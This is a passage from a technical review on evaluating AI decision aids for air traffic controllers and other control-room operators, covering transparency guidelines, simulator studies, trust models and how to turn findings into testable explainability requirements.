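Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, drew twenty guidelines from the experiment, controllers' feedback and workshops. The table groups related guidelines, paraphrases them, and compares them with the experimental results alone.

| Guideline | Recommendation or claim | Do the data support it? |
|---|---|---|
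| 1.1 | Study which models best balance preference and optimisation | Untested: no model combined the two |
| 1.2, 2.2 | Collect plenty of data on each person, and consider synthetic data | Yes for the first part, since 36 conflicts each were too few. The value of synthetic data is untested |
| 2.1 | Involve users in developing the model | Untested |
| 2.3 | Personalise the target separation | Some support, from the exploratory analysis |
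| 2.4 | Personalised systems need less transparency | No |
| 2.5, 2.9 | Expect controllers' preferences to differ | Yes |
| 2.6 | Controllers are more likely to accept personalised advice | Mixed: the effect reversed in Italy's conflict A |
| 2.7 | Advice based on group preferences has no added benefit | No: it did better than optimised advice in Sweden's conflict B |
| 2.8, 2.10 | Explore personalisation, and use it where a risk assessment allows | Reasonable to explore, but the experiment did not establish that it is safe |
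| 2.11 | Give advice before the operator has decided | Untested: timing varied together with other features |
| 2.12 | Personalise what matters to an operator and what they do consistently | Partly: inconsistent choices made personal models unstable |
| 2.13 | Optimise, adjust for preferences where appropriate, and explain disagreements | Untested as a combination |
| 3.1 | Increase transparency where operator and system differ, or where the operator doesn't understand | No clear benefit: controllers with different preferences tended to respond less favourably |
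| 3.2 | Use diagrams of constraints to increase transparency | Feasible, but without a significant main effect on rated understanding |
| 3.3 | Transparency may not increase acceptance, and may reduce it | Yes for the first part; only a tendency for the second |
| 3.4 | Transparency improves understanding and helps operators judge advice | No: there was no main effect on understanding and no test with unsafe advice |
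| 3.5 | Tailor transparency to the individual | Untested |

Guideline 2.4 is the riskiest. Cocchioni and colleagues argue that transparency isn't required as long as the system is doing the right thing. But a controller needs information to know whether it is. A personalised aid may also repeat the operator's mistakes, a danger that Westin, Borst and Hilburn had already acknowledged. If a controller tends to overlook aircraft approaching from behind, an aid trained on that controller's decisions could overlook them too, and its advice would seem familiar. The participants were more cautious than the guideline and were reluctant to accept every solution without inspecting it first, according to *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research results service.

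*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) revised the guidelines by combining MAHALO's results with those of ARTIMATION, a project that tested three kinds of explanation on 11 controllers and 10 students. It dropped guidelines 2.5 to 2.8 and softened 2.4 to say that personalisation "may reduce the need" for transparency. It also added a recommendation to consider transparency for work without tight time limits, partly because the experts in ARTIMATION doubted that the visual explanations would improve performance. The experts' opinion is useful, but it doesn't show that controllers under pressure decide better with less information. The project teams presented the guidelines to experts at the EU's aviation safety agency, so an unsupported guideline could influence more than one product.

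The most promising idea for the adviser is to show the target separation and let the controller adjust it. Westin and colleagues suggest exploring adjustable separation in future systems, but the team would still need an experiment with some unsafe turns before making it a requirement.

### Comparing interface prototypes

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) compared whole interfaces instead of separate features. Their "digital controller" directs some aircraft alone and asks a human controller for help when necessary. In *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*, Böhm, Meier and colleagues first showed ten experts three ways to present these requests. The first used text on flight strips, the narrow panels that list an aircraft's details. The second used a separate display with a copy of the radar picture, a short text and buttons. The third relied on speech,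 and the team dropped it because the sound disturbed controllers' concentration.

Four controllers and six other experts then tried prototypes of the remaining two. Each trial began with a still image of traffic on the main display. After a tone, the participant dealt with a request on the prototype, then returned to the main image and tried to spot what had changed. The requests concerned a conflict, an emergency and a redirected aircraft.

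| Measure | Flight strips | Separate display |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 10 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Shifts of gaze between displays | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Time to deal with the request | 19.6 seconds | 18.9 seconds |
| Changes noticed | 67% | 63% |

The participants preferred the separate display but noticed slightly fewer changes with it overall. In the emergency scenario, they noticed 63 per cent of changes with the separate display and 44 per cent with flight strips, but flight strips did better in the other two scenarios. With ten people, one person's result can move such a percentage by ten points or more. Böhm and colleagues report no significance tests and rightly describe the results as general tendencies.

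The separate display included a copy of the radar picture, so participants had less reason to look back at the main display. This could explain the fewer shifts of gaze, which Böhm and colleagues interpret as a sign of better understanding. At work, operators who look back less could miss something on the main display. The two prototypes also differed in layout, graphics and controls, so designers can't tell from the preference which feature to require.

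In their comments, participants asked for the new functions to be built into the main radar display. Böhm and colleagues recommend this, and it is a good idea for the next prototype, but it is not yet a tested requirement because neither prototype worked that way. MAHALO isolated its displays better than the DLR study and used moving traffic, while the DLR study quickly ruled out a design that controllers would have found distracting. A team can use a quick comparison like DLR's to decide which designs to test in a full experiment.

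### Power grid and rail control rooms

The DLR and MAHALO systems proposed a single action, but some control room aids offer several plans. GridOptions, which helps power grid operators relieve overloaded lines, presents a range of options with evidence for and against each. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues describe it as the first AI-based decision aid used in a transmission grid control room and write that its approach reduces over- and underreliance. But their paper presents a framework, not an experiment, so it can't show how operators respond when one of the plans is based on a bad forecast.

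Rail simulations may need several participants at once. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025) describes an aid that suggests solutions to train dispatchers. Dispatchers currently usually telephone the people who set the signals, and each change to the plan means more calls. A simulator that leaves out those calls might make the aid look easier to use than it is, or fail to show the work it saves. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) covers drivers, traffic controllers and network controllers, and combines a simulation involving several roles with task analysis and other evidence. It concerns automatic train driving, so its results would not transfer directly to an aid that only gives advice.

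According to CORDIS, AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic, has a test plan with 12 scenarios and 62 performance indicators. Software agents simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, a kind of deliberate disruption that MAHALO did not include. Separate protocols measure workload, trust and user experience. With so many indicators, some will probably improve by chance, so the team should decide in advance which ones would justify a requirement.

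### What simulator experiments cannot settle

Experts are scarce, so samples are small and null results are hard to interpret. A simple comparison of two displays, each used by the same 18 people, has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. With 14 people, the difference has to be about 0.8. MAHALO's null result for transparency therefore does not rule out smaller effects, helpful or harmful.

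The controllers in MAHALO were available for only three hours, which limited the number of scenarios. Trust can take much longer to develop. Westin, Borst and Hilburn note that controllers may need to use an aid before they trust it, but may be unwilling to use it until they do. The researchers suggest starting with advice that closely matches the controller's own solutions, then gradually introducing better ones. A three-hour experiment can't show whether this works.

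Simulated failures also have to be much more common than real ones. If the adviser proposed an unsafe turn once in 500 conflicts, 20 controllers handling 50 conflicts each would see about two unsafe turns in total. The team could make one turn in ten unsafe, but controllers would soon learn to check, and would probably reject more unsafe turns than they would at work. To reduce this problem, the team could begin with a long run of good advice and separately analyse how each controller responds to the adviser's first failure, although this leaves only one observation per person.

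Participants may be more careful than they would be at work because they know someone is watching, or less careful because they know no real aircraft can collide, so the team can't simply correct the result in one direction. They may also test the aid in ways they wouldn't at work. Westin, Borst and Hilburn cite an experiment in which some students agreed with a diagnostic aid in most trials even though it was wrong in 20 per cent of them. The researcher suggested that the students were trying to find out how reliable it was.

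Separating the effects of features that vary together takes more runs than most experts have time for. In MAHALO, the optimised advice differed from the other kinds in its timing, the size of the turn and the target separation. Testing every combination of two values for each feature would require eight versions of the advice. With the same three displays and two conflicts, each controller would have to complete 48 runs instead of 18.

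## Computer models of the operator

A computer can put an operator model through 48 simulator runs in seconds, so designers can discard weak designs before recruiting participants. The value of the results depends on what the model represents and whose behaviour researchers used to fit it.

### Trust and workload as hidden states

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a model that estimates a person's trust and workload from their behaviour, then uses the estimates to choose how much information an aid should show. They fitted it to data from an online game. Players searched 15 buildings per mission, some with gunmen inside, and a robot scouted each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but a player in light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds. The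 robot was right 70 per cent of the time, which the players did not know.

Each player completed one mission with each of three displays. The low-transparency display gave only the robot's report and recommendation. The medium one added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed, and the high one also had seven thermal images from inside the building.

The model is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and the latest action, and "partially observable" means the aid has to infer the state from what the person does.

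| Part | In the game |
|---|---|
| States | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Actions | The transparency level, which the aid can choose, together with two things it can't: the recommendation and whether the previous one was right |
| Observations | Whether the player complies, and the response time |
| Reward | A penalty for each second lost to searches, injuries and slow responses |

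A weight between 0 and 1 sets the importance of good decisions relative to quick ones in the reward.

The aid keeps a belief, b(s), which is the probability of each state s. After an action a and an observation o, it calculates the new probability of each state s′:

b′(s′) = p(o | s′, a) × Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ N

The sum predicts how the state may have changed. The term in front gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. Dividing by N, the total of the numerators for all states, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

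This example uses illustrative numbers to update the air traffic adviser's estimate of the controller's trust, leaving workload aside. The probability that trust is high starts at 0.7. The adviser proposes a turn with the medium display, under which high trust stays high with probability 0.9 and low trust becomes high with probability 0.3. The predicted probability of high trust is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. The controller then rejects the turn, which happens with probability 0.1 when trust is high and 0.6 when it is low. The probability of high trust and a rejection is 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072, and the probability of low trust and a rejection is 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.168, so the total probability of a rejection is 0.24. The new probability of high trust is 0.072 ÷ 0.24 = 0.30. The model updates its workload estimate from response times in the same way.

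The model's trust variable is close to plain compliance. In the fitted version, players with high trust agreed with the robot 97.87 per cent of the time, and players with low trust disagreed 99.71 per cent of the time. The model would not distinguish a controller who rejects a turn because they have spotted a third aircraft from one who has lost faith in the adviser. Within a given trust state, the chance of compliance is also the same whether the current advice is right or wrong. The model can therefore predict how often people will follow advice, but not whether their reliance is appropriate.

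### How the fitted policy did with people

Akash and colleagues used data from 196 players to calculate a policy, a rule for which display to show in each situation, for each of three weights. At 0.50, the policy never showed the thermal images because they slowed players down too much. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed them when players' trust was probably very high, to discourage players from agreeing too readily.

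The researchers then tested the policies on new players, 100 in one study and 97 in another. Always showing the images led to the best decisions and the slowest responses. All three policies fell between the fixed low and fixed high displays on both measures. The 0.91 policy led to better decisions but slower responses than the fixed medium display. A higher weight brought results closer to those of the fixed high display.

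The model correctly predicted which way the weight would shift the balance between accuracy and speed for new participants. But no policy produced more correct decisions than the fixed high display. A team whose performance requirement covered only correct decisions would have done best to show everything all the time, as the three-display experiment had already suggested.

The policies sometimes changed the display rapidly from one building to the next, but the model's data came from missions with a single display. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out the effect of such changes. Information that comes and goes could itself add to a controller's workload.

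### Whether an explanation contains the answer

Some explanations fail because they lack information the operator needs. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) check for this in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* by replacing the user with a learning algorithm. The researcher picks a question with a known answer and assembles many cases, each containing exactly what a user would see. The algorithm learns from some cases and answers the question for new ones. The researcher repeats this for each candidate explanation and with no explanation.

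One of their questions was whether an AI's output would rise if a particular input rose. They compared LIME, which fits a simple formula to the AI's behaviour around one case, with SHAP, which divides an output among the inputs that produced it, and with a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each input. Twenty online workers then tried each version.

| Information given | Algorithm's accuracy after 1,000 training cases | People's accuracy |
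|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |

LIME worked best for both the algorithm and people, but the algorithm scored 30 points higher with it because only some people learned to use it. The smaller differences did not hold for people. The algorithm did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did worse. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from differences that small.

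The method can also indicate how many cases to show at once. With SHAP, the algorithm was 63.2 per cent accurate at determining whether the AI's training data contained a particular error when given one case at a time, and 99.8 per cent accurate when given 100. Chen and colleagues therefore showed people 1,000 cases together in scatter plots.

A pass proves that the information is present and that a learner can extract it from the number of examples used, but not that an operator will notice it or understand it in time. A failure proves only that this algorithm did not find the answer. If several algorithms fail with plenty of data, the explanation probably lacks the information, although an operator may be able to supply it from experience.

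In the hypothetical test where controllers accepted 55 of 100 unsafe turns, the team could first have used an algorithm to identify which aircraft the adviser had left out of its calculation. The explanation that a turn "leaves the widest gap" would probably not have made the algorithm more accurate, so the team could have dropped it before recruiting any controllers. But the marks on checked aircraft would have passed easily, because an algorithm doesn't overlook one unmarked aircraft among twenty the way a controller might.

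There is less evidence from working settings. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied the method to fraud detection and found no significant difference between three explanations, as had an earlier study of people. Both studies could have missed a real difference because their samples gave them limited statistical power.

### Memory, attention and effort

A cognitive model tries to reproduce the steps in a person's reasoning, so it can suggest why they fail to use information that is in front of them. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted an AI's outputs, such as whether it would rate a wine as good, from five attributes. Some explanations had bars showing how strongly each attribute counted for or against an output. All the students learned to add these up, looking mostly at the longest bars. Other explanations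 showed only how important each attribute was, without the direction. Some students then gave up on the explanation, while others memorised patterns in the bars and ignored the wine's values, which is a poor strategy because an attribute's importance depends on its value.

Rawshan and colleagues wrote a program for each strategy and gave each program a fallible memory. A remembered example counts for more if it resembles the present case and for less as it ages. With a decay rate of 0.5, for instance, an example four times as old counts half as much. These programs matched people's decisions in a second study better than ordinary machine-learning stand-ins did. The practical lesson is that an explanation should show direction as well as importance, which would have been hard to learn from an accuracy score. But the students were predicting what an AI would say, not deciding whether it was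 right, as a controller must.

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) builds on the idea that people weigh the effort of understanding an explanation against how much it might improve their decision. If controllers do the same, a long explanation that works in light traffic will go unread in heavy traffic. The team can test this prediction in a simulator.

### Language models as simulated participants

Researchers have also started giving study materials to large language models and treating the answers as if they came from participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested this with 14 models and adapted versions of five published studies. It compared how people and models ranked the explanations, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The correlation averaged 0.65 overall and 0.67 for the study of reliance.

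The reliance result is weaker than it looks. All 14 models scored above zero, but there were only three conditions to rank, and a random order of three scores 0.5 or better half the time. Only four models reproduced the human order exactly. Kenny and colleagues also set aside a second reliance task because the models did so well without advice that advice could help them little.

Their explanation of why rankings can be correct despite prediction errors is still useful. Suppose controllers reject 80 per cent of unsafe turns with one display and 60 per cent with another, and a language model predicts 95 and 70 per cent. The predictions are 15 and 10 points too high, but the order is right because the errors differ by only 5 points, less than the real gap of 20. If the real gap were 3 points, the same errors could reverse the order.

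Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared language models' predictions of how often people rely on an AI with the rates found in a human study. Participants in that study saw the start of an AI's answer and chose either to rely on it or to look the answer up. The study reported 15 reliance rates, covering five subject areas and three levels of confidence in the AI's wording. The best model's predictions were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its error on the differences between subject areas was 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 points if it had predicted no differences. Another model ranked the 15 rates well, with a correlation of 0.87, but its average error was 30.9 points.

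Wang and Hu used open models of up to 72 billion parameters, older than most of those in the other study, and newer models may do better. So far, the two studies together suggest that language models can sometimes rank conditions correctly while getting the levels badly wrong. A threshold such as "reject at least 80 per cent of unsafe turns" is a level, so a language model can't supply it even if it ranks displays correctly.

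Language models can also score well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could predict another AI's classifications, half of which were mistakes. On several datasets, the models scored above 0.7 when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, and explanations changed few of their predictions. Replacing the names with labels such as "Class_1" created a new problem, because a dummy explanation that only revealed the hidden name beat every real method. The paper recommends including such a dummy as a check. In a test of the adviser's highlight, a language model might likewise work out from the aircraft's positions that a turn is unsafe, and the team would wrongly attribute this to the highlight unless they also ran the test without it.

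Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that language models responded differently from people when small changes in wording greatly altered a question's meaning. This was true even of a model trained on psychological data. They want researchers to validate language models against people for every new application, which removes much of the saving from using models instead of people. A model may still be worthwhile if a team has dozens of displays to compare and can check the ranking of a few of them with controllers.

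### Simulating the mission

A team can also simulate the mission to answer questions that an analysis on paper leaves open. In *USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft*, a US Naval Postgraduate School project, Drake, Gatlin and colleagues (2022) took this approach for a future Marine Corps aircraft whose crew would launch drones and work with them on reconnaissance and strike missions. They divided the mission into tasks, from planning to handover, applied interdependence analysis to each, and wrote system requirements from the ratings. They also designed an exploratory experiment with pilot and co-pilot stations in a virtual South China Sea, along with measures of observability, the crew's cognition and other factors.

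Interdependence analysis has already established that the controller must see how old the adviser's weather data are, but not how old is too old. The team could replay 1,000 recorded conflicts with weather data of different ages. Suppose the adviser proposes 3 unsafe turns per 100 when the data are up to four minutes old, and 11 per 100 when they are six minutes old. Four minutes then becomes the provisional age at which the adviser must mark the data. This replay needs no operator because it measures only the adviser's errors, but testing whether controllers heed the mark does require people.

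### Turning a model's output into a provisional threshold

A threshold for the controllers' own behaviour needs a model that connects it to the result the team wants. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a simple one for decisions that are either right or wrong:

Team accuracy = P × A + P × (1 − A) × (1 − F) + (1 − P) × A × H

P is the person's accuracy without the aid, and A is the aid's accuracy. F is the share of wrong advice that people follow when their own judgement was right, and H is the share of right advice that they follow when their own judgement was wrong.

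Suppose that, in deliberately difficult test traffic, controllers alone choose a safe turn in 85 per cent of conflicts, the adviser in 90 per cent, and H is 80 per cent. The team wants safe turns in 94 per cent of conflicts. The formula becomes 0.765 + 0.085 × (1 − F) + 0.108, so 1 − F must be at least 0.79. As a provisional threshold, controllers who first chose a safe turn must reject about 80 per cent of the adviser's unsafe turns. To measure this, the simulator has to record each controller's choice before it shows the advice.

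That threshold depends heavily on H, falling to 63 per cent if H is 90 per cent and rising to 95 per cent if H is 70 per cent. F and H are also linked, because a display that makes controllers warier in general will lower both. The formula assumes that controllers and the adviser make mistakes independently. If both tend to miss the same third aircraft, the team will do worse than the formula predicts. The threshold should therefore stay on record with its assumptions and range until an experiment with controllers confirms or replaces it.

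### Why a fitted model may not transfer

The adviser's 90 per cent accuracy could be an average of 98 per cent in clear weather and 70 per cent near storms. With the other numbers unchanged, the team would reach 95 per cent in clear weather even if controllers followed every unsafe turn. Near storms, the team would reach only 93 per cent even if every controller who was right rejected every unsafe turn. The 80 per cent threshold is therefore unnecessary in clear weather and would not be enough to meet the target near storms.

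Akash and colleagues' game is just as sensitive to the error rate. When the robot was 70 per cent accurate, a player who always followed its advice to wear light armour lost an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds per building, compared with 7 for ignoring it and wearing heavy armour. Making players warier of that advice therefore saved time. At 80 per cent accuracy, the two choices would lose the same amount of time. At 90 per cent, following the advice would lose only 5 seconds, so the same display policy could do harm. The fitted probabilities would probably change too, since players would see fewer failures.

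The study population also matters. Akash and colleagues' players were online workers who earned $1.50 and risked a 20-second delay, whereas an air traffic controller has years of training and faces much higher stakes. A review of reliance studies, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), warns that relying on lay users and crowd workers limits what such studies reveal about the people who will use a system. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) cites experiments suggesting that the stakes of a decision also affect how well people calibrate their trust.

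A team can check for these problems by recording the model's predictions, then comparing them with the results of a small simulator experiment with controllers. If the model predicts that controllers will reject 80 per cent of unsafe turns but they reject only 45 per cent, the team should refit the model to the controllers' data or stop using it to choose designs.

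## From a finding to a written, testable requirement

A finding describes what certain people did in certain conditions, while a requirement applies to a product that other people will use elsewhere. Getting from one to the other takes seven moves:

1. State the finding with its size and conditions.
2. Name the presumed cause.
3. Check whether the users, time pressure and error rate match the new setting.
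4. State what the operator needs.
5. Write the requirement.
6. Attach an acceptance criterion.
7. Record the link back to the evidence.

Vagueness early in requirements work causes problems later. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (RE is requirements engineering), had eight practitioners at Daimler Truck think aloud as they gathered, wrote and checked explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature. The participants disagreed from the start about what an explanation was, and in brainstorming they drifted towards familiar system properties. Those who wrote structured sentences weren't sure how to make them measurable, and those who drew use case diagrams ended up without acceptance criteria. By the checking stage, many discussions were about whether the wording was clear rather than whether an explanation would help anyone decide.

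These results are preliminary. Only two or three people tried each technique, and no group followed a stricter process for comparison. The study shows where the difficulties arise, but it can't show that the seven moves would remove them.

### The finding and its presumed cause

The derivation for the air traffic adviser can start from the hypothetical test in which controllers missed most of the unsafe turns. The full finding, with illustrative numbers, is that 20 controllers accepted 880 of 900 safe turns and 55 of 100 unsafe ones when they had 12 aircraft on the display and four minutes to decide. In every unsafe case, the adviser's ranking had left out a third aircraft. Shortening this to "controllers trust the adviser too much" would drop the conditions and make a claim about attitudes, which the test didn't measure.

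Suppose the simulator's log also records when controllers measured the distance between two aircraft, which takes several clicks. They measured the gap to the third aircraft in 38 of the 45 cases where they rejected the unsafe turn, and in only 4 of the 55 where they accepted it. The presumed cause of the acceptances is that measuring by hand is too slow, so controllers seldom do it.

The log also fits another explanation. Controllers may have measured the gap only after noticing that the third aircraft looked close. In that case, the problem is that the other controllers overlooked the aircraft, and the adviser should draw attention to it, as the highlight on unchecked aircraft does. If the problem is instead that measuring is too slow, the adviser should show the distance. A displayed distance that accounts for every aircraft could help in both cases, if controllers read it. The team chooses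 the distance but records both explanations, because it will need them if the test fails.

### Whether the finding fits the new setting

Next, the team compares the test with the control room where the adviser will run.

| Condition | In the test (illustrative) | At work (illustrative) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Controllers with at least five years' experience | Newly qualified controllers as well | The next test includes both |
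| Time pressure | 12 aircraft, four minutes to decide | Up to 20 aircraft, sometimes two minutes | Controllers must be able to read the information at a glance |
| Error rate | One turn in 10 unsafe | One turn in 500 unsafe | Controllers at work may catch even fewer than 45 per cent |

None of these differences makes the problem less likely at work, so the finding still justifies a requirement. But the team shouldn't treat 45 per cent as an estimate of what happens in the control room.

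Published findings need the same check. The clinicians in Sporsem and colleagues' study wanted to test an AI's prediction against their own assessment, and air traffic controllers probably have a similar need. But the clinicians had time to replay a video, and controllers may not.

### From the need to a first draft

The team states the need without choosing a display. Before accepting a turn, the controller needs to know how close the turn would bring the aircraft to any other aircraft, and whether turning is better than staying on the present course.

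McDermott and colleagues suggest user stories as an optional step between interview notes and requirements. A user story has the form "As a controller, I want to see how close a turn brings an aircraft to all the others, so that I can reject a turn that creates a new conflict." The "so that" clause is the most useful part because it preserves the reason for the request. The "I want" clause is riskier because people readily ask for information they won't use.

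An explanation may not be the best response to a need. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi and colleagues) distinguishes between replying to the user, explaining something within the software, and changing the system so that the need shrinks or disappears. The team should therefore ask why the adviser left out the third aircraft. If the ranking model skips any aircraft whose planned route is missing from its data, the first remedy is to supply more of the routes.

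Some will still be missing. The adviser could project those aircraft straight ahead from the radar and withhold any turn that seems to lead too close to one. But an aircraft without a planned route may be about to change course, and a controller who has just spoken to its pilot may know that. Withholding the turns would remove some good options, so the team decides to show the projected distance and leave the judgement to the controller. The first draft reads:

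- When the adviser proposes a turn, the adviser shall display the predicted closest distance with and without that turn within one second.

"Predicted closest distance" means the smallest horizontal distance, over the next ten minutes, between the aircraft that would turn and any other aircraft on the radar at the same height.

The words "any other aircraft on the radar" are essential. Suppose two aircraft will pass 3 miles apart if left alone, and the proposed turn would separate them by 8 miles but bring one within 2 miles of a third aircraft. Under this definition, the display shows "3 without, 2 with", so the controller can see that the turn makes matters worse. If the calculation used only the aircraft in the ranking, the display would show "3 without, 8 with", and the new feature would make a dangerous turn more persuasive.

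### The Köhl template and what it omits

*Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) provides a widely cited template for explainability requirements. A non-functional requirement constrains how, or how well, a system works rather than naming a function. As Sporsem and colleagues quote it, the template requires a system to be explainable for a target group, in a context, with respect to one aspect of the explanandum (the thing that needs explaining). For example, the adviser must be explainable for controllers on duty, during a predicted conflict, with respect to how a proposed turn would affect other aircraft.

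The template rules out the sentence "The adviser shall be explainable" because, as the related paper *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) states, a system is explainable only to a particular group and about a particular thing. For example, an explanation of the ranking model that satisfies its developer may be useless to a controller.

But the completed template still isn't testable. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) object that the underlying definition doesn't specify what to explain, which could be a system's reasoning, its intentions or the internals of its model. Their own definition adds an explainer and the information it gives. The explainer matters because, according to *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, another system or even a human expert can produce the explanation. Unless the context excludes it, an instructor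 could satisfy the requirement by explaining the turn the next day.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, keep a version of the template as their top-level requirement and place nine others beneath it, including timing, scope, correctness and a measurable gain in understanding. They also add a goal to the definition of an explanation. This table applies the template and the main additions to the adviser:

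| Part | For the adviser (illustrative) | In the template? |
|---|---|---|
| System | The adviser | Yes |
| Audience | Controllers on duty | Yes |
| Context | A predicted conflict, with two to four minutes to decide | Yes |
| Thing and aspect to explain | A proposed turn's effect on other aircraft | Yes |
| Explainer and information | The adviser shows two distances | No |
| Timing | Within one second | No |
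| Correctness | Within 0.2 nautical miles of an independent calculation | No |
| Goal and measure | Controllers reject at least 80 per cent of unsafe turns | No |

Leue and colleagues set a stricter standard of correctness than this, as they want explanations to follow from provably correct models. They concede that models of a system's surroundings are idealised. Nobody can prove where an aircraft will be in six minutes, so the adviser needs a tolerance instead of a proof. They checked their list only against two invented traffic scenarios. The list is useful for spotting what a draft may lack, but there is no evidence yet that requirements written from it lead to better systems.

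### Checking the wording

Obaidi and colleagues provide a checklist for the draft requirement. They collected 24 candidate properties of a good requirement from the literature, checked them against interviews with three developers, and removed three that overlapped with others or did not concern wording. Twenty practitioners then rated the remaining 21, and the researchers selected ten.

| Property | What the writer should do | In the adviser's requirement |
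|---|---|---|
| Unambiguity | Use precise words with one meaning | "Within one second", not "promptly" |
| Clarity | Write short, active sentences | "The adviser shall display" |
| Understandability | Use plain, consistent language | "Closest distance", not "CPA" |
| Verifiability | Give measurable criteria | A replay can check the time and the distances |
| Readability | Avoid needless complexity | The definition is outside the sentence |
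| Structuredness | Follow a template | Trigger, system, "shall", response, limit |
| Singularity | Cover one thing at a time | Explaining the ranking needs its own requirement |
| Objectivity | Leave out value judgements | "A turn", not "a good turn" |
| Terminological clarity | Define the terms | "Predicted closest distance" has a definition |
| Completeness | State the actor, trigger, behaviour and outcome | All four are present |

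Obaidi and colleagues left correctness off the list, even though it was among the practitioners' top choices, because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement matches the user's need. The version of the adviser's requirement that produced "3 without, 8 with" could therefore pass all ten checks.

The researchers built the checklist into a tool in which a language model, GPT-4o-mini, drafts requirements, scores them and suggests changes. Six practitioners, mostly requirements and software engineers, each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time per requirement fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, a saving of 23.5 per cent, with a confidence interval from zero to 57 per cent. Everyone wrote by hand first, so practice could explain some of the saving. The participants had the checklist in both conditions, so the comparison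 doesn't measure whether the checklist itself helps.

Eighteen software developers then rated the requirements, and their ratings showed no significant difference in how well written the requirements were or how much they would help with implementation. With so few raters, the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction. One of the worst-rated requirements from the tool was for explanations to make a mathematics app "easier to understand", with no mention of which parts were confusing or how to check the result.

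For the adviser, 26 seconds is trivial compared with the weeks that interviews and simulator tests take. A tool like this can catch a missing time limit, but someone still has to find out what controllers need.

### General requirements, design patterns and meta-requirements

Teams can adapt some requirements from published work. In *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017) summarised 39 research papers and rewrote their advice as general requirements under the ten themes of the MITRE interviews. Each requirement has a number that links it to its source, and some include a reason.

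The 2018 MITRE guide describes two ways to adapt them. In the top-down approach, the team picks a general requirement and uses interview notes to make it specific. For an automated telescope, "redirect the automation's tasks" became two requirements, that the operator can change the scan pattern and that the operator can intervene if the system starts to close the dome. For the adviser, a general requirement to let people compare solutions quickly could become a requirement to display distances with and without a turn. In the bottom-up approach, the team groups similar interview comments within a theme, then writes a user story or requirement for each group.

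Both approaches can stop too early. The telescope requirements have no time limits or acceptance criteria. In the guide's bottom-up example, a comment that the system should indicate its confidence became a user story about preventing over- and underreliance, although nothing in the comment suggests that showing confidence levels would prevent either. A source number identifies a paper but doesn't give the size of an effect in similar conditions, so the team still has to read the paper and go through the first three moves.

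Design patterns are reusable solutions to recurring design problems. In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) developed ten for a system that helps paediatricians with diagnosis. Experienced paediatricians first rated the importance of 20 kinds of information in different situations, including one in which the system disagreed with them. The researchers then designed a pattern for each group of needs and tested the patterns in a mock-up. One pattern shows the information that supports a diagnosis alongside the information that contradicts it. The adviser's designers could do the same by showing that a turn widens one gap and narrows another. However, a product can't fail a test for leaving out a pattern, because a pattern is only a suggestion.

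A meta-requirement applies to a whole class of systems. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) derived five meta-requirements from theories of explanation and evidence from six nursing staff and six AI experts. They then split each into two design principles that describe how to meet it. One meta-requirement calls for natural language, several media and interactive dialogue. This suits the home-care staff they studied, some of whom wanted videos of procedures such as applying a bandage. A controller with two minutes to act has no time for a dialogue, so the adviser's team would be right to set this meta-requirement aside for urgent conflicts.

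| Statement | What it provides | Example for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-requirement | A goal for a class of systems | Help operators make sense of advice in terms of their own work |
| General requirement | A "shall" statement that a team must adapt | Let people compare solutions quickly |
| Design pattern | A reusable solution | Show evidence for and against together |
| Requirement | A testable obligation on one product | Display two distances within one second |

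### Acceptance criteria

The team can test the feature requirement with only a replay of recorded traffic. It could use 200 conflicts, 20 of them involving an aircraft without a planned route. Both distances must appear within one second every time, and at least 99 per cent of them must be within 0.2 nautical miles of the result from a separate program that uses the full radar data. The team can't check the "with" distance against the recording, because the aircraft usually didn't make the proposed turn.

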